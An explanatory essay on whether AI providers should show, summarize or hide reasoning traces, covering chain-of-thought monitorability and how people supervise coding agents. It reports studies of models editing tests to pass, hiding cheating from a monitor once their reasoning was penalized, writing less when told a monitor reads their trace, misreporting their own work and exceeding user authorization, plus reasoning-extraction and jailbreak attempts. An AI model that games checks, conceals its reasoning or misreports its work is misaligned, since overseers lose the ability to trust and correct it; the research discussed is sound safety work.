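Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls visible reasoning "a boon for AI safety researchers", even though the article is mainly about how unfaithful it can be. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), reasoning traces can reveal risks that final outputs don't, but most third-party evaluators can only send a model queries and observe its outputs. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), from a group that tests reasoning models, urges developers to share the entire reasoning, or at least the details that lead directly to the answer.

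The most developed argument comes from Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They list five conditions for detecting misbehavior by reading a trace. The model must need written reasoning for complex work, and the text must be both readable and faithful. The monitor must also catch harmful behavior, and reading the trace must reveal something that watching the model's actions does not. AI companies publish their own scores for some of these conditions, but outsiders can't reproduce the scores without the traces. Davies and Bearman therefore want qualified third parties to have access to the raw text and relevant details of how the model is built.

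Davies and Bearman think the matter is becoming more urgent. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning than earlier models and could do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Davies and Bearman also cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. Because that system belongs to the provider, the incident is a good reason to keep traces readable and let auditors see them, but it has no bearing on whether users should see them.

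### Who should get the full trace

People who favor visibility disagree about how far it should go. Many of the Gemini protesters wanted raw traces back for everyone, or at least as an option. Others in *Massive Regression* proposed compromises to address Google's presumed fear that competitors would copy the model. Google could show the raw text on the website but not through the API, or show it only to accounts with verified billing.

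*Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proposes three tiers of access to a model's reasoning. Academic researchers would get the full raw trace, with ethics reviews for sensitive subjects and a ban on redistributing it. Businesses would buy restricted access under licenses that forbid reverse-engineering the model, with fines of up to 200% of the license fee. General users would get a complete but concise step-by-step account, without the model's repetitions and detours, and could switch between a simpler and a more detailed version.

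*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), an essay in the newsletter Asimov Addendum, proposes giving full traces to enterprise customers who use AI in critical applications, enough data to safety researchers to test their methods, and auditable decision processes to regulators of high-risk systems. It doesn't call for DeepSeek's policy of showing everything to everyone.

Graded access fits the research argument well but the oversight argument rather badly. Academics would study a trace too late to stop the agent. The user at the screen could stop it, but under Chen and colleagues' scheme an ordinary user would get an edited account. The essay's enterprise tier would help with live supervision, but only for customers whose work counts as critical, which probably excludes a programmer about to lose a week of unsaved code.

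Some people in that position ask for much less than the raw trace. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, from July 2026, a developer gave one OpenAI model the same coin-weighing puzzle through the paid API and through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The API summary had whole paragraphs about what the model was trying to do, while the Codex summary had shrunk to headings such as "Designing 12-coin weighing strategy". The developer wanted the paragraphs back. abdoomalik also accepted that raw reasoning may not always be suitable for display, and asked to see the agent's assumptions, plan, choice of tools, files being changed and next steps as it worked.

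## The case for summarizing or hiding the reasoning

OpenAI withheld the raw trace of its very first reasoning model, o1, and explained why on the day of release. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) runs through the grounds quickly, but there are four:

- Monitoring. By reading the trace, OpenAI hoped to "read the mind" of the model and look for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. The company thought this would work only if the model could write freely, so it could not train the trace to follow its policies or suit users' tastes.
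- Unaligned text. A model that writes freely may write things OpenAI wouldn't accept in an answer, and the company didn't want users to see them.
- User experience, which the announcement mentions without elaborating.
- Competitive advantage, again without elaboration. Willison took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other developers to train their models on reasoning it had invested in.

OpenAI admitted that the decision had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it taught the model to include useful ideas from the trace in its answer. That helps someone checking the answer, but not someone deciding whether to interrupt.

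The announcement isn't entirely consistent. OpenAI wrote that it couldn't train policy compliance onto the trace, but it also reported good results from "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought". On its harder tests with harmful prompts, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), o1-preview responded safely 93.4% of the time and the older GPT-4o 71.4%. Perhaps OpenAI taught the model to consult the policies while reasoning and left the rest of the trace alone. Even then, the trace wasn't quite as free of policy training as OpenAI implied when it argued for hiding it.

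### Reasons from Anthropic and Google

Anthropic made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning trace visible in February 2025, but it also listed drawbacks of doing so, and these are its early reasons for hiding reasoning. It had skipped its usual character training for the trace, to give the model as much freedom as possible in reaching answers, and expected some users to find the result frustrating. It didn't know whether the trace was faithful. It also worried that attackers could study the trace to write better jailbreaks. More speculatively, a model that learned during training that its reasoning would be shown might start to reason in less predictable ways, or deliberately hide some of its thoughts. Anthropic expected these security problems to get worse as models became more capable.

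In its current documentation, which is much terser, Anthropic says that summaries keep the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse" and that answers start sooner when the summaries are left out. It doesn't specify there what misuse it means. The 2025 post suggests jailbreaks, and the API's "reasoning_extraction" refusals suggest that Anthropic may also be worried about copying.

Google's first explanation was that summaries made the Gemini app a better product. Kilpatrick wrote in a reply in Ji_LingXuan's thread in May 2025 that very few people did or would read the raw reasoning in the app. Kilpatrick didn't extend this argument to developers, and Google had kept raw traces in AI Studio because developers had a use for them. Google had removed raw traces from the API some months earlier, so the summaries gave API customers some view of the reasoning when they previously had none.

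By February 2026 Google was also guarding Gemini's reasoning traces. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that companies and researchers around the world had tried to copy Gemini's abilities through distillation, which Google forbids without permission and considers intellectual property theft. In one campaign, someone sent more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce its abilities in languages other than English. Google says it recognized the attack in real time and protected the traces. The group mentions that Google typically summarizes traces before users see them, but does not say that copying was the reason for the switch in 2025.

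### How showing the trace could spoil it

If OpenAI is right about monitoring, users have a reason of their own to accept a hidden trace, because hiding it keeps the models they rely on easier to police. Spelled out, the argument goes something like this:

1. A company that shows users the trace comes under pressure to make it presentable.
2. The company responds by training the model to write more presentable traces.
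3. Under that training, the model learns to leave incriminating material out of the trace while continuing to misbehave.
4. The company then loses one of its best ways to detect misbehavior.
5. A separate model can write a presentable summary for users, which relieves the pressure and leaves the trace alone.

Experimental evidence directly supports the claim about concealment. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a reasoning model received partly written programs and instructions to make all the tests pass. A second model, GPT-4o, monitored it for cheating and caught far more when it could read the trace as well as the actions, because the reasoning model often stated its plans there in phrases like "Let's hack".

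OpenAI then penalized the model during training whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. The model cheated less and completed more tasks honestly, but the monitor now missed almost all the remaining cheating. In one example, the model's trace contains an ordinary discussion of several possible causes of a bug, but the model then edits the test so that it can't fail. OpenAI let the monitor read only the trace in this part of the experiment. A monitor that also saw the edit might well have caught the cheating.

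This was strong, deliberate pressure on the trace. OpenAI found that light pressure could make a model more capable and better behaved, but warned that developers would have trouble telling when concealment had begun. It recommended leaving traces unrestricted, accepting that this could make them unfit for users to see, and suggested a "summarizer or sanitizer" for companies that wanted to show users something.

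The first two steps have much weaker support. Training changes a model, but showing its text to a user doesn't, and a company can display a trace while refusing to train on it. Anthropic seems to have done roughly that with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It didn't apply character training to the trace, warned users about the tone, and encrypted the small part it considered dangerous. Claude 4 introduced summaries for long traces about three months later, but the earlier release shows that a company can publish reasoning without first training the model to make it presentable.

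Showing users the trace could still affect training indirectly. Suppose a user sees their question described as silly in the trace and gives a good answer a thumbs-down. If the company trains on user ratings, it penalizes the model for its trace, even though nobody decided to grade traces. A promise not to train on the trace would therefore have to cover ratings from people who had seen it.

Summaries weaken this effect without removing it, because a summary of a rude trace may also be rude. Showing neither traces nor summaries would remove it, but so would leaving those ratings out of training, which would take nothing away from users. On the whole, the argument supports a rule against training on traces much more strongly than a rule against showing them.

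### Hidden traces that got graded anyway

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally trained on some reasoning traces. During reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, OpenAI uses other models as graders, and some of these graders could read the traces of the attempts they were scoring. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group that saw an early draft of the disclosure, explains in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI found the error by building a system to detect this kind of grading and running it on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts.

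Users had never seen these traces in raw form, so hiding them did not prevent the error. Anthropic made a similar mistake. A late 2025 change to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) says the company had continued not to train on the model's chain of thought. According to Redwood Research, graders could see the traces in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three later models, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos. An automatic check on what graders can read would have caught both errors, and a company could run one regardless of what it shows users.

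OpenAI concluded that the accident probably hadn't done much damage. Graders that saw the trace agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders that didn't see it agreed with each other when given slightly different instructions. The monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can work out what a model did, also stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on the score, but it didn't do a rerun for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

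Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining worry is that there was an effect too rare for these measurements to detect. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalized it only in those cases. That would be 15 attempts in a million (0.1% of 1.5%). The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error. The reviewer guesses that the whole training run may have involved ten trillion tokens. If so, the model would still have had about 150 million tokens from which to learn not to mention such things, and the monitorability score might not change at all.

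The reviewer estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the accident suppressed this sort of evidence. Even if it did, a monitor would probably still detect a harmful action while the model was planning it, but OpenAI would have lost an early sign that the model had bad goals.

The review also describes two ways a trace can become less revealing even when no grader reads it. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the output of older ones, which may pass on the older models' habits, and rewarding a model for its answers can change how it reasons. The reviewer thinks either could easily matter more than the accident did. If so, a company could keep its traces hidden and ungraded, and they could still become less revealing.

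### Can a model control what it writes?

That seems to have happened at OpenAI in 2026. Early in the year, the evidence was encouraging. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 models on standard problems, each with an instruction about how to reason, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Often a model noted in its trace that it was breaking the instruction and kept doing so. A model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase probably can't disguise a plan either, although the researchers acknowledged that following a harmless instruction is only a stand-in for hiding bad intentions.

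GPT-6 Astra overturned the result within months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) looks at traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions in 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. In one example, researchers told the models not to reason about a trivia question. Astra filled its trace with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

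OpenAI doesn't yet know why this happened. It is fairly confident that no significant direct grading of traces was involved, and it doubts that a change in the model's design was responsible. Outsiders were less sure that the design wasn't responsible. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* covers the reaction to reports that OpenAI had trained Astra with recurrent depth, which lets a model do more of its computing internally before it writes anything. One critic, Greenblatt, wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but didn't deny that the company had used the technique.

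Astra complicates the monitoring argument because it shows that hiding the raw trace isn't enough to keep it useful for monitoring. OpenAI showed users a summary instead of the raw trace and, as far as it knows, didn't grade the trace to any significant extent, yet the trace still became substantially less useful for monitoring. The decline might have been even worse if the traces had been public and OpenAI had been under pressure to tidy them up.

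Astra also makes Anthropic's speculative worry from 2025 look more reasonable. In one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its trace led it to write much less, so an audience can apparently affect the trace without any further training. But hiding the trace from users still leaves the provider's own monitor as an audience, and OpenAI has announced that it uses one.

### How much a trace is worth

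Protecting a reasoning trace for monitoring makes sense only if the trace contains accurate information about the model. Anthropic's results in 2025 suggested that models "very often" base decisions on factors that don't appear in their reasoning, and the company concluded that it couldn't make strong arguments about safety from monitoring alone.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, is even more skeptical. In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, Kambhampati and coauthors object to treating these texts as "reasoning traces". In several experiments, models trained on false traces with correct answers solved problems as well as models trained on carefully prepared traces. So a trace might help a model reach an answer without explaining how it got there. Reinforcement learning often checks only the final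 result, so it doesn't specifically train the model to write traces that make sense to a person.

The Astra card contains more recent examples. One set of health questions apparently tests whether a patient's opinion sways the model. The added information shifted Astra's answers, but the trace contained what looked like an independent medical rationale. A reader would have had little chance of spotting the influence, even in a long trace. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the added information more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. When Astra cheated on impossible coding tasks, it tended to describe the workaround as normal restructuring of the code, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had said more plainly that it was bypassing a constraint.

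A monitor only needs the trace to contain some sign of trouble when there is trouble, not a full explanation. Such a sign is more likely to appear when the model can't do the task without writing things down. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly solve hard math problems while doing other work, a monitor with access to everything always detected this, because the problems were too difficult for the model to solve without written reasoning.

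Models can do a growing range of tasks without writing out their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated how hard a math problem Astra could solve without a reasoning trace, measuring difficulty as a length of time. The estimate was 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Longer reasoning traces generally revealed more in OpenAI's tests. Astra's traces revealed less than its predecessor's, and much of that difference came from Astra writing less. At medium effort, its traces were considerably shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. If ChatGPT showed users the raw text at that setting, they would sometimes see almost nothing. Runs that take several minutes are the hardest for a person to follow, but their traces are probably also the most informative.

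If a reasoning trace is unfaithful, the provider has some reason not to present it as an explanation. That isn't a reason to show a summary instead, because a summary of an unfaithful trace is still unfaithful and may add mistakes of its own.

### What a summary can leave out

Summaries have the clear advantage that people can understand them. Kambhampati describes DeepSeek-R1 producing 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem, and suggests, as the cynical explanation, that OpenAI hid o1's traces partly so that people wouldn't notice how incoherent they were. Kambhampati compares summarizing to a teacher solving a new problem after many false starts, then explaining it in whatever way students will find easiest to follow. That works well for teaching, but a supervisor may need to know about the false starts, particularly while the model is making one.

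Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but it doesn't publish an error rate with the claim. Which ideas are key depends on what the reader wants to do. In one of OpenAI's examples of cheating from 2025, the model decides to add a function that skips every test because part of the program doesn't exist yet. This could be summarized as skipping the tests or as updating the test configuration. The second summary would be true but would give the user no reason to interrupt.

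Summarizing the reasoning is harder when the summarizer also has to sanitize it. OpenAI proposed the sanitizer so that users wouldn't see reasoning that violates its policies. But a company would rather not display a line like "Let's hack", which is also the most useful line in the trace for someone supervising the agent. OpenAI's proposal doesn't address this conflict. A provider could have the summarizer report such a plan in neutral language, though users would have to trust the provider that it does.

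The first few lines of summaries from Anthropic's older models are more detailed, and Anthropic calls them "particularly helpful for prompt engineering". They could also show a user early on that the model had misread the request.

### The provider can still read it

Critics object that hiding the trace lets the provider keep a means of oversight that the user loses. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) strengthens the objection, saying that monitoring a model's reasoning can be "far more effective" than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. Someone who sees an agent's tool calls but not its reasoning has only the weaker evidence. According to the Astra card, highly destructive actions usually stand out by themselves, but subtle misbehavior can look just like an honest mistake.

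Providers can fairly reply that users benefit from monitoring even if they never read the reasoning themselves. A person reading at normal speed gets through about 5% of a trace while the model is working, but a monitoring model can read all of it. When OpenAI released Astra, it extended its monitoring to all outside customers' use of the model that involves tools, which takes significant computing power. The internal version of the monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work.

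But these monitors look for misalignment, such as sabotage or an agent exceeding its authority, rather than misunderstood requests. In the earlier example, an agent decides that a login test is out of date and plans to rewrite it. This plan may not look suspicious to OpenAI, and only the user may know that the test is correct. Misread instructions were one of the most common problems in the study of real coding sessions, and a provider's monitor is in a poor position to catch them.

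Users could run their own monitors. gck1 built a crude one, a helper program that watches Claude's reasoning for telltale phrases. The argument about concealment doesn't rule this out, provided the company doesn't use the monitors' findings to train the model. An application that receives only a summary can still run a limited monitor.

The critics also complain that outsiders have to trust the provider's account of its own monitoring. OpenAI has partly addressed this. It says on its alignment blog that it has added monitorability results to the published safety reports of several older models. It also says it has released the code and data for its tests, except for some that rely on private data, so that other developers can use them. But outsiders would still need the traces to run the tests on OpenAI's models.

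A few invited organizations get some access to reasoning traces. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its traces on two of those days. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's traces, so it used the older GPT-5.5 for one comparison. Redwood's reviewer found OpenAI's conclusions about accidental grading reasonable if the company was being straightforward, but "absolutely not convincing" to someone who assumed that it had selected the evidence to look good. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions after seeing a draft of the review. These arrangements help the public judge whether a model is safe to release, but they don't help a user decide whether to interrupt it.

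### Which reasons support a blank screen?

Most of the providers' reasons are reasons not to show the *raw* trace. Few of them favor showing nothing over showing a summary:

| Reason | Who mainly benefits | Is a summary enough? | Does it support showing nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the trace useful for monitoring | Users and the public, through the provider | Yes, if the company doesn't train on the trace | Slightly, if the company trains on user ratings |
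| Keeping harmful or unaligned text from users | Users, the public and the provider's reputation | Yes, if it still reports bad plans | Only for the passages concerned |
| Making jailbreaks harder | The public and the provider | Probably, in most cases | Perhaps on dangerous subjects |
| Readability | Users | Yes | No |
| A faster first word | Users | No, since the summary causes the delay | Yes, where nobody would read it |
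| Preventing copying | The provider | Largely | Somewhat, since even a summary gives something away |

Preventing copying is the clearest example of a reason that protects the provider. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that copying a model through distillation doesn't typically put average users at risk, and that the danger falls mainly on model developers and companies that offer models as a service. The public has some stake, since someone could copy a model's abilities into a system without safety measures. But the provider's secrecy does little to help a user who can't tell whether an agent is about to change the wrong file. A 300-word summary of a 15,000-word trace already withholds most of what a competitor would want.

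Jailbreaks are harder to classify, because if a trace shows an attacker how the model decides whether to refuse, other people may come to harm, and the provider has a duty to them as well as to the user. Anthropic originally encrypted only the potentially harmful passages and showed the rest. That may have hidden too little if attackers could learn from ordinary reasoning about refusals. Anthropic named jailbreaks as a risk but did not report how often attackers had exploited visible reasoning, so the size of the risk is hard to judge.

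Kilpatrick's point about readers is a good reason to hide the reasoning by default, but not to remove it, because the few people who open it may be the ones with the most at stake. The Claude app shows a timer with a summary one click away, which suits both those people and the ones who don't open it.

The remaining argument for hiding the reasoning is speed. Anthropic recommends the "omitted" setting for applications that don't show reasoning to users, which clearly makes sense because nobody loses anything. But "omitted" is also the default on its current models, so it applies to every developer who hasn't considered the question, including those whose users wait several minutes for an agent to finish. Anthropic describes the delay that summaries add as minimal.

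## The case for stepping in at chosen points instead of watching

Some researchers and product designers think people shouldn't have to watch an agent work, although much of the argument about hidden reasoning rests on the assumption that somebody is watching. One participant in a Microsoft study of a web-browsing agent said that "watching what it's doing the whole time .. defeats the whole purpose". Having to sit and read takes up the time people hoped to save by handing over the task.

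The alternative to watching is to involve the person at a few chosen points and leave them free in between. They can still interrupt, and the agent can call them back. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes this as the usual arrangement in software engineering, where the developer stays nearby, "able to interrupt, but mostly not involved". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

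Someone who can read only 5% of a trace while the model works may do better to spend that time reading a short plan. Most actions also don't need to be watched. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled from its API were irreversible. But Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that users have to find a problem before they can fix it. Someone who is doing something else may not find it.

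### How Magentic-UI divides the work

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research that combines most of these controls. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, assigns steps to other agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. It can also assign a step to the user.

The Orchestrator starts by listing its intended steps in plain language, after asking about the request if it is unclear. The user can edit the list or ask for changes, and the agents don't start until the user accepts it. In one example, someone wants a charger for a Surface laptop and the agent plans to look on Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger can correct the plan in seconds, before the agent spends several minutes shopping in the wrong place. Plans are short, with a median of two steps on three of the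 four benchmarks the researchers used. If the Orchestrator later proposes a new plan, the user must approve that too.

With a plan to review, the user might also have caught the mistake in the earlier example, where an agent wrongly decided that a login test was out of date. "Rewrite the outdated test" would be hard to miss in a list of two steps. But the agent decided this while reasoning about the task, so a plan written beforehand might have listed only "find and fix the cause of the failure".

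While the agents work, the user can watch the browser live, pause at any point, take over the browser and hand it back. Someone booking a shuttle could interrupt to pick a different seat. The Orchestrator can also ask the user for clarification or for help with something like a CAPTCHA, but it is instructed to try the other agents first. The researchers chose the wording of that instruction by trying out the system, because they had no objective measure of when an agent should interrupt a person.

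The last control is the action guard, which holds some actions until the user approves them. Developers label each type of action in advance:

- Always irreversible, such as uploading a file. The user has to approve it.
- Never irreversible, such as scrolling a page. It goes ahead.
- Maybe irreversible, such as clicking a button. A language model decides whether to ask the user.

Most of the difficulty is in the "maybe" category, since one click might open a menu and another might pay for a pizza.

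Mozannar and colleagues tested whether occasional help improves an AI system's accuracy by having a language model play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Magentic-UI answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information about each question, including a human-written plan for solving it. It asked for help in only 10% of the tasks, but the simulated user also commented on plans and supplied the final answer when the agents had none, which happened in 18% of tasks. With a simulated user who ran on a stronger model but had no extra information, Magentic-UI answered 42.6% correctly. A little expert help can therefore improve accuracy considerably, but the experiment doesn't show that real people would know when to offer it.

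Twelve people then tried the system for an hour, running three tasks at once. They often edited plans. They wanted to approve payments, but half saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Some wanted an option besides yes and no when the system asked for approval. Four asked for a way to return to a completed step, change it and rerun the task from there, especially when an error had happened while they weren't watching. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site but let it continue, saying "I'm just gonna trust it."

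Participants complained most about waiting. In a separate benchmark of web tasks, the median run took 114 seconds when Magentic-UI succeeded and 237 seconds when it failed, so a long wait was some evidence of failure. But successes outnumbered failures by more than four to one, so presumably many of the slow runs succeeded.

### What Claude Code's users do

In February 2026, Anthropic published its study of how people supervise AI in practice, based on millions of interactions with Claude Code and its API. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. Users could turn these requests off, which the company calls full auto-approval, and could interrupt at any time.

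The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had barely changed in months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell back somewhat. Since the rise was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out, Anthropic suspects that growing trust, harder tasks and product improvements all contributed. The user can just wait for a typical turn to finish, so the choice between watching and stepping in matters mainly for the rare long ones.

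New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic explains that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. It takes the increase in interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring".

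Claude sorted the reasons for stopping into groups, using 500,000 interruptions by users and 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

| Why users interrupted | Share | Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To add technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice of approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
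| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

About one interruption in six had to do with slow, stuck or excessive work. A user can judge from elapsed time alone that an agent is taking too long. Another 14% of interruptions came from users who had what they needed or wanted to do the next part themselves. Only the 32% that added context or corrections clearly resemble catching a mistake, and some of those users were just supplying information. If the shares are the same for experienced users, they interrupt to add context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

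### When the agent asks first

An agent that stops to ask a question doesn't need anyone watching it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and wants other developers to do the same with their models. The company acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

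The independent dataset in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The researchers were surprised that their figure for agent stops was so much lower than Anthropic's.

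The two groups of users may differ, since people who publish their coding sessions are not typical. The definitions may differ too. Anthropic might count offering a choice of approaches or waiting for test results as a stop, while Baumann and colleagues might treat either as the normal end of a turn. Without a common definition, the claim that Claude asks more often than people interrupt is hard to generalize beyond Anthropic's data.

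Relying on the agent to ask also fails when it is wrong but sure of itself. The agent that considers the login test outdated has no reason to check with the user. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 22.58% of the breakdowns involved an agent misreporting its own work, for instance by saying something had succeeded when it hadn't. Such an agent won't ask for help, even if it was trained to ask about ambiguous requests. Few of the breakdowns were visibly resolved in the logs, and the developer had to correct the agent explicitly in 91.49% of those that were.

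### Do more interruptions mean closer monitoring?

Some of the rise in interruptions could come from the shift to auto-approval, since people who use it can't object by refusing an action and have to interrupt instead. Suppose interruption rates with and without auto-approval stay fixed, and only the share of auto-approval changes, from 20% to 40%. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9%, people would have to interrupt 21% of auto-approved turns and 1% of the rest. (This roughly equates shares of sessions with shares of turns.) A gap that large seems unlikely, so experienced users probably differ in some other way as well.

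Experienced users may be watching more carefully, but Anthropic also suggests that they may take on harder tasks, which would need more input from any user. Selection could matter too. The comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. People who use a tool that heavily were probably unusual from the start, and some who got poor results will have quit.

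A bigger problem is that the data don't show which errors went unnoticed. If experienced users correct the agent in 3% of turns, they are excellent supervisors if 4% of turns needed correcting, but poor ones if 30% did. Anthropic also reports that interventions among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. It treats that as good news too. Both readings may be right, since a better model needs less correction, but then a change in either direction can look like healthy oversight.

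In SWE-chat, most corrections came after the agent had finished. Users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, about ten times as often as they interrupted. They may still have been paying attention during the turn, since the median Claude Code turn in that dataset lasted about 20 seconds and it is often easier to let the agent finish and then complain. Waiting is a bigger problem in the longest turns, which reached 55 minutes at the 99.9th percentile. People who let the agent write practically all their code pushed back about as often as everyone else, so they weren't just accepting whatever it produced.

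Anthropic also had Claude label the interactions, and its privacy rules prevented staff from checking the underlying data by hand. In the API data, Claude estimated that a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, but the true figures may be lower because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The company was studying its own product, and its main policy conclusion, that regulators shouldn't require human approval of every action, suits a business that sells agents. Anthropic is open about most of these limits. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. The study is good evidence that people change how they supervise as they gain experience, but weak evidence that they supervise well.

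### Plans get more scrutiny than permission prompts

Later data from Anthropic fit the idea that people concentrate on a few decisions. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, with 12 for experts and 5 for novices.

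Experts also reached a verified success in 15% of troubled sessions, compared with 4% for novices. But Claude rated people's expertise partly by whether they tended to correct it, so the rating already includes some skill at supervision.

Asking for approval too often seems to make the approval worthless. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. Plans may contain more to disagree with, so the company also ran a controlled test in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the usual prompts. They refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer with a real database at stake might be more careful. However, many users had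 stopped reviewing commands altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

Anthropic responded by having a model do most of the approving. In auto mode, the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August 14, 2026, a classifier checks potentially risky actions before they run. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user, so a model now determines many of the points at which the user steps in. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

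Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not Claude's reasoning, partly so that Claude can't talk it into a bad decision. A check like this works just as well when the user can't see the reasoning. But auto mode lets Claude edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, because the user can review those edits later. The agent with the mistaken plan could therefore rewrite the login test without anything stopping it.

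Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behavior, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. In most of the missed cases, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

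### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has written a version of this approach into law. Article 14 of its AI Act says that providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
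- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Reaching a "safe state" requires more than a hard stop. If someone cuts off an agent while it is moving customer records between two databases, some records may be missing and others duplicated. Halting safely might mean finishing the transfer or reversing it.

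Article 14 doesn't mention reasoning traces, and whether a person can properly monitor a system that hides its reasoning probably depends on the system. It also doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Oversight measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, which leaves room for the kind of oversight Anthropic favors. The law is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces from a distance. The organization using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

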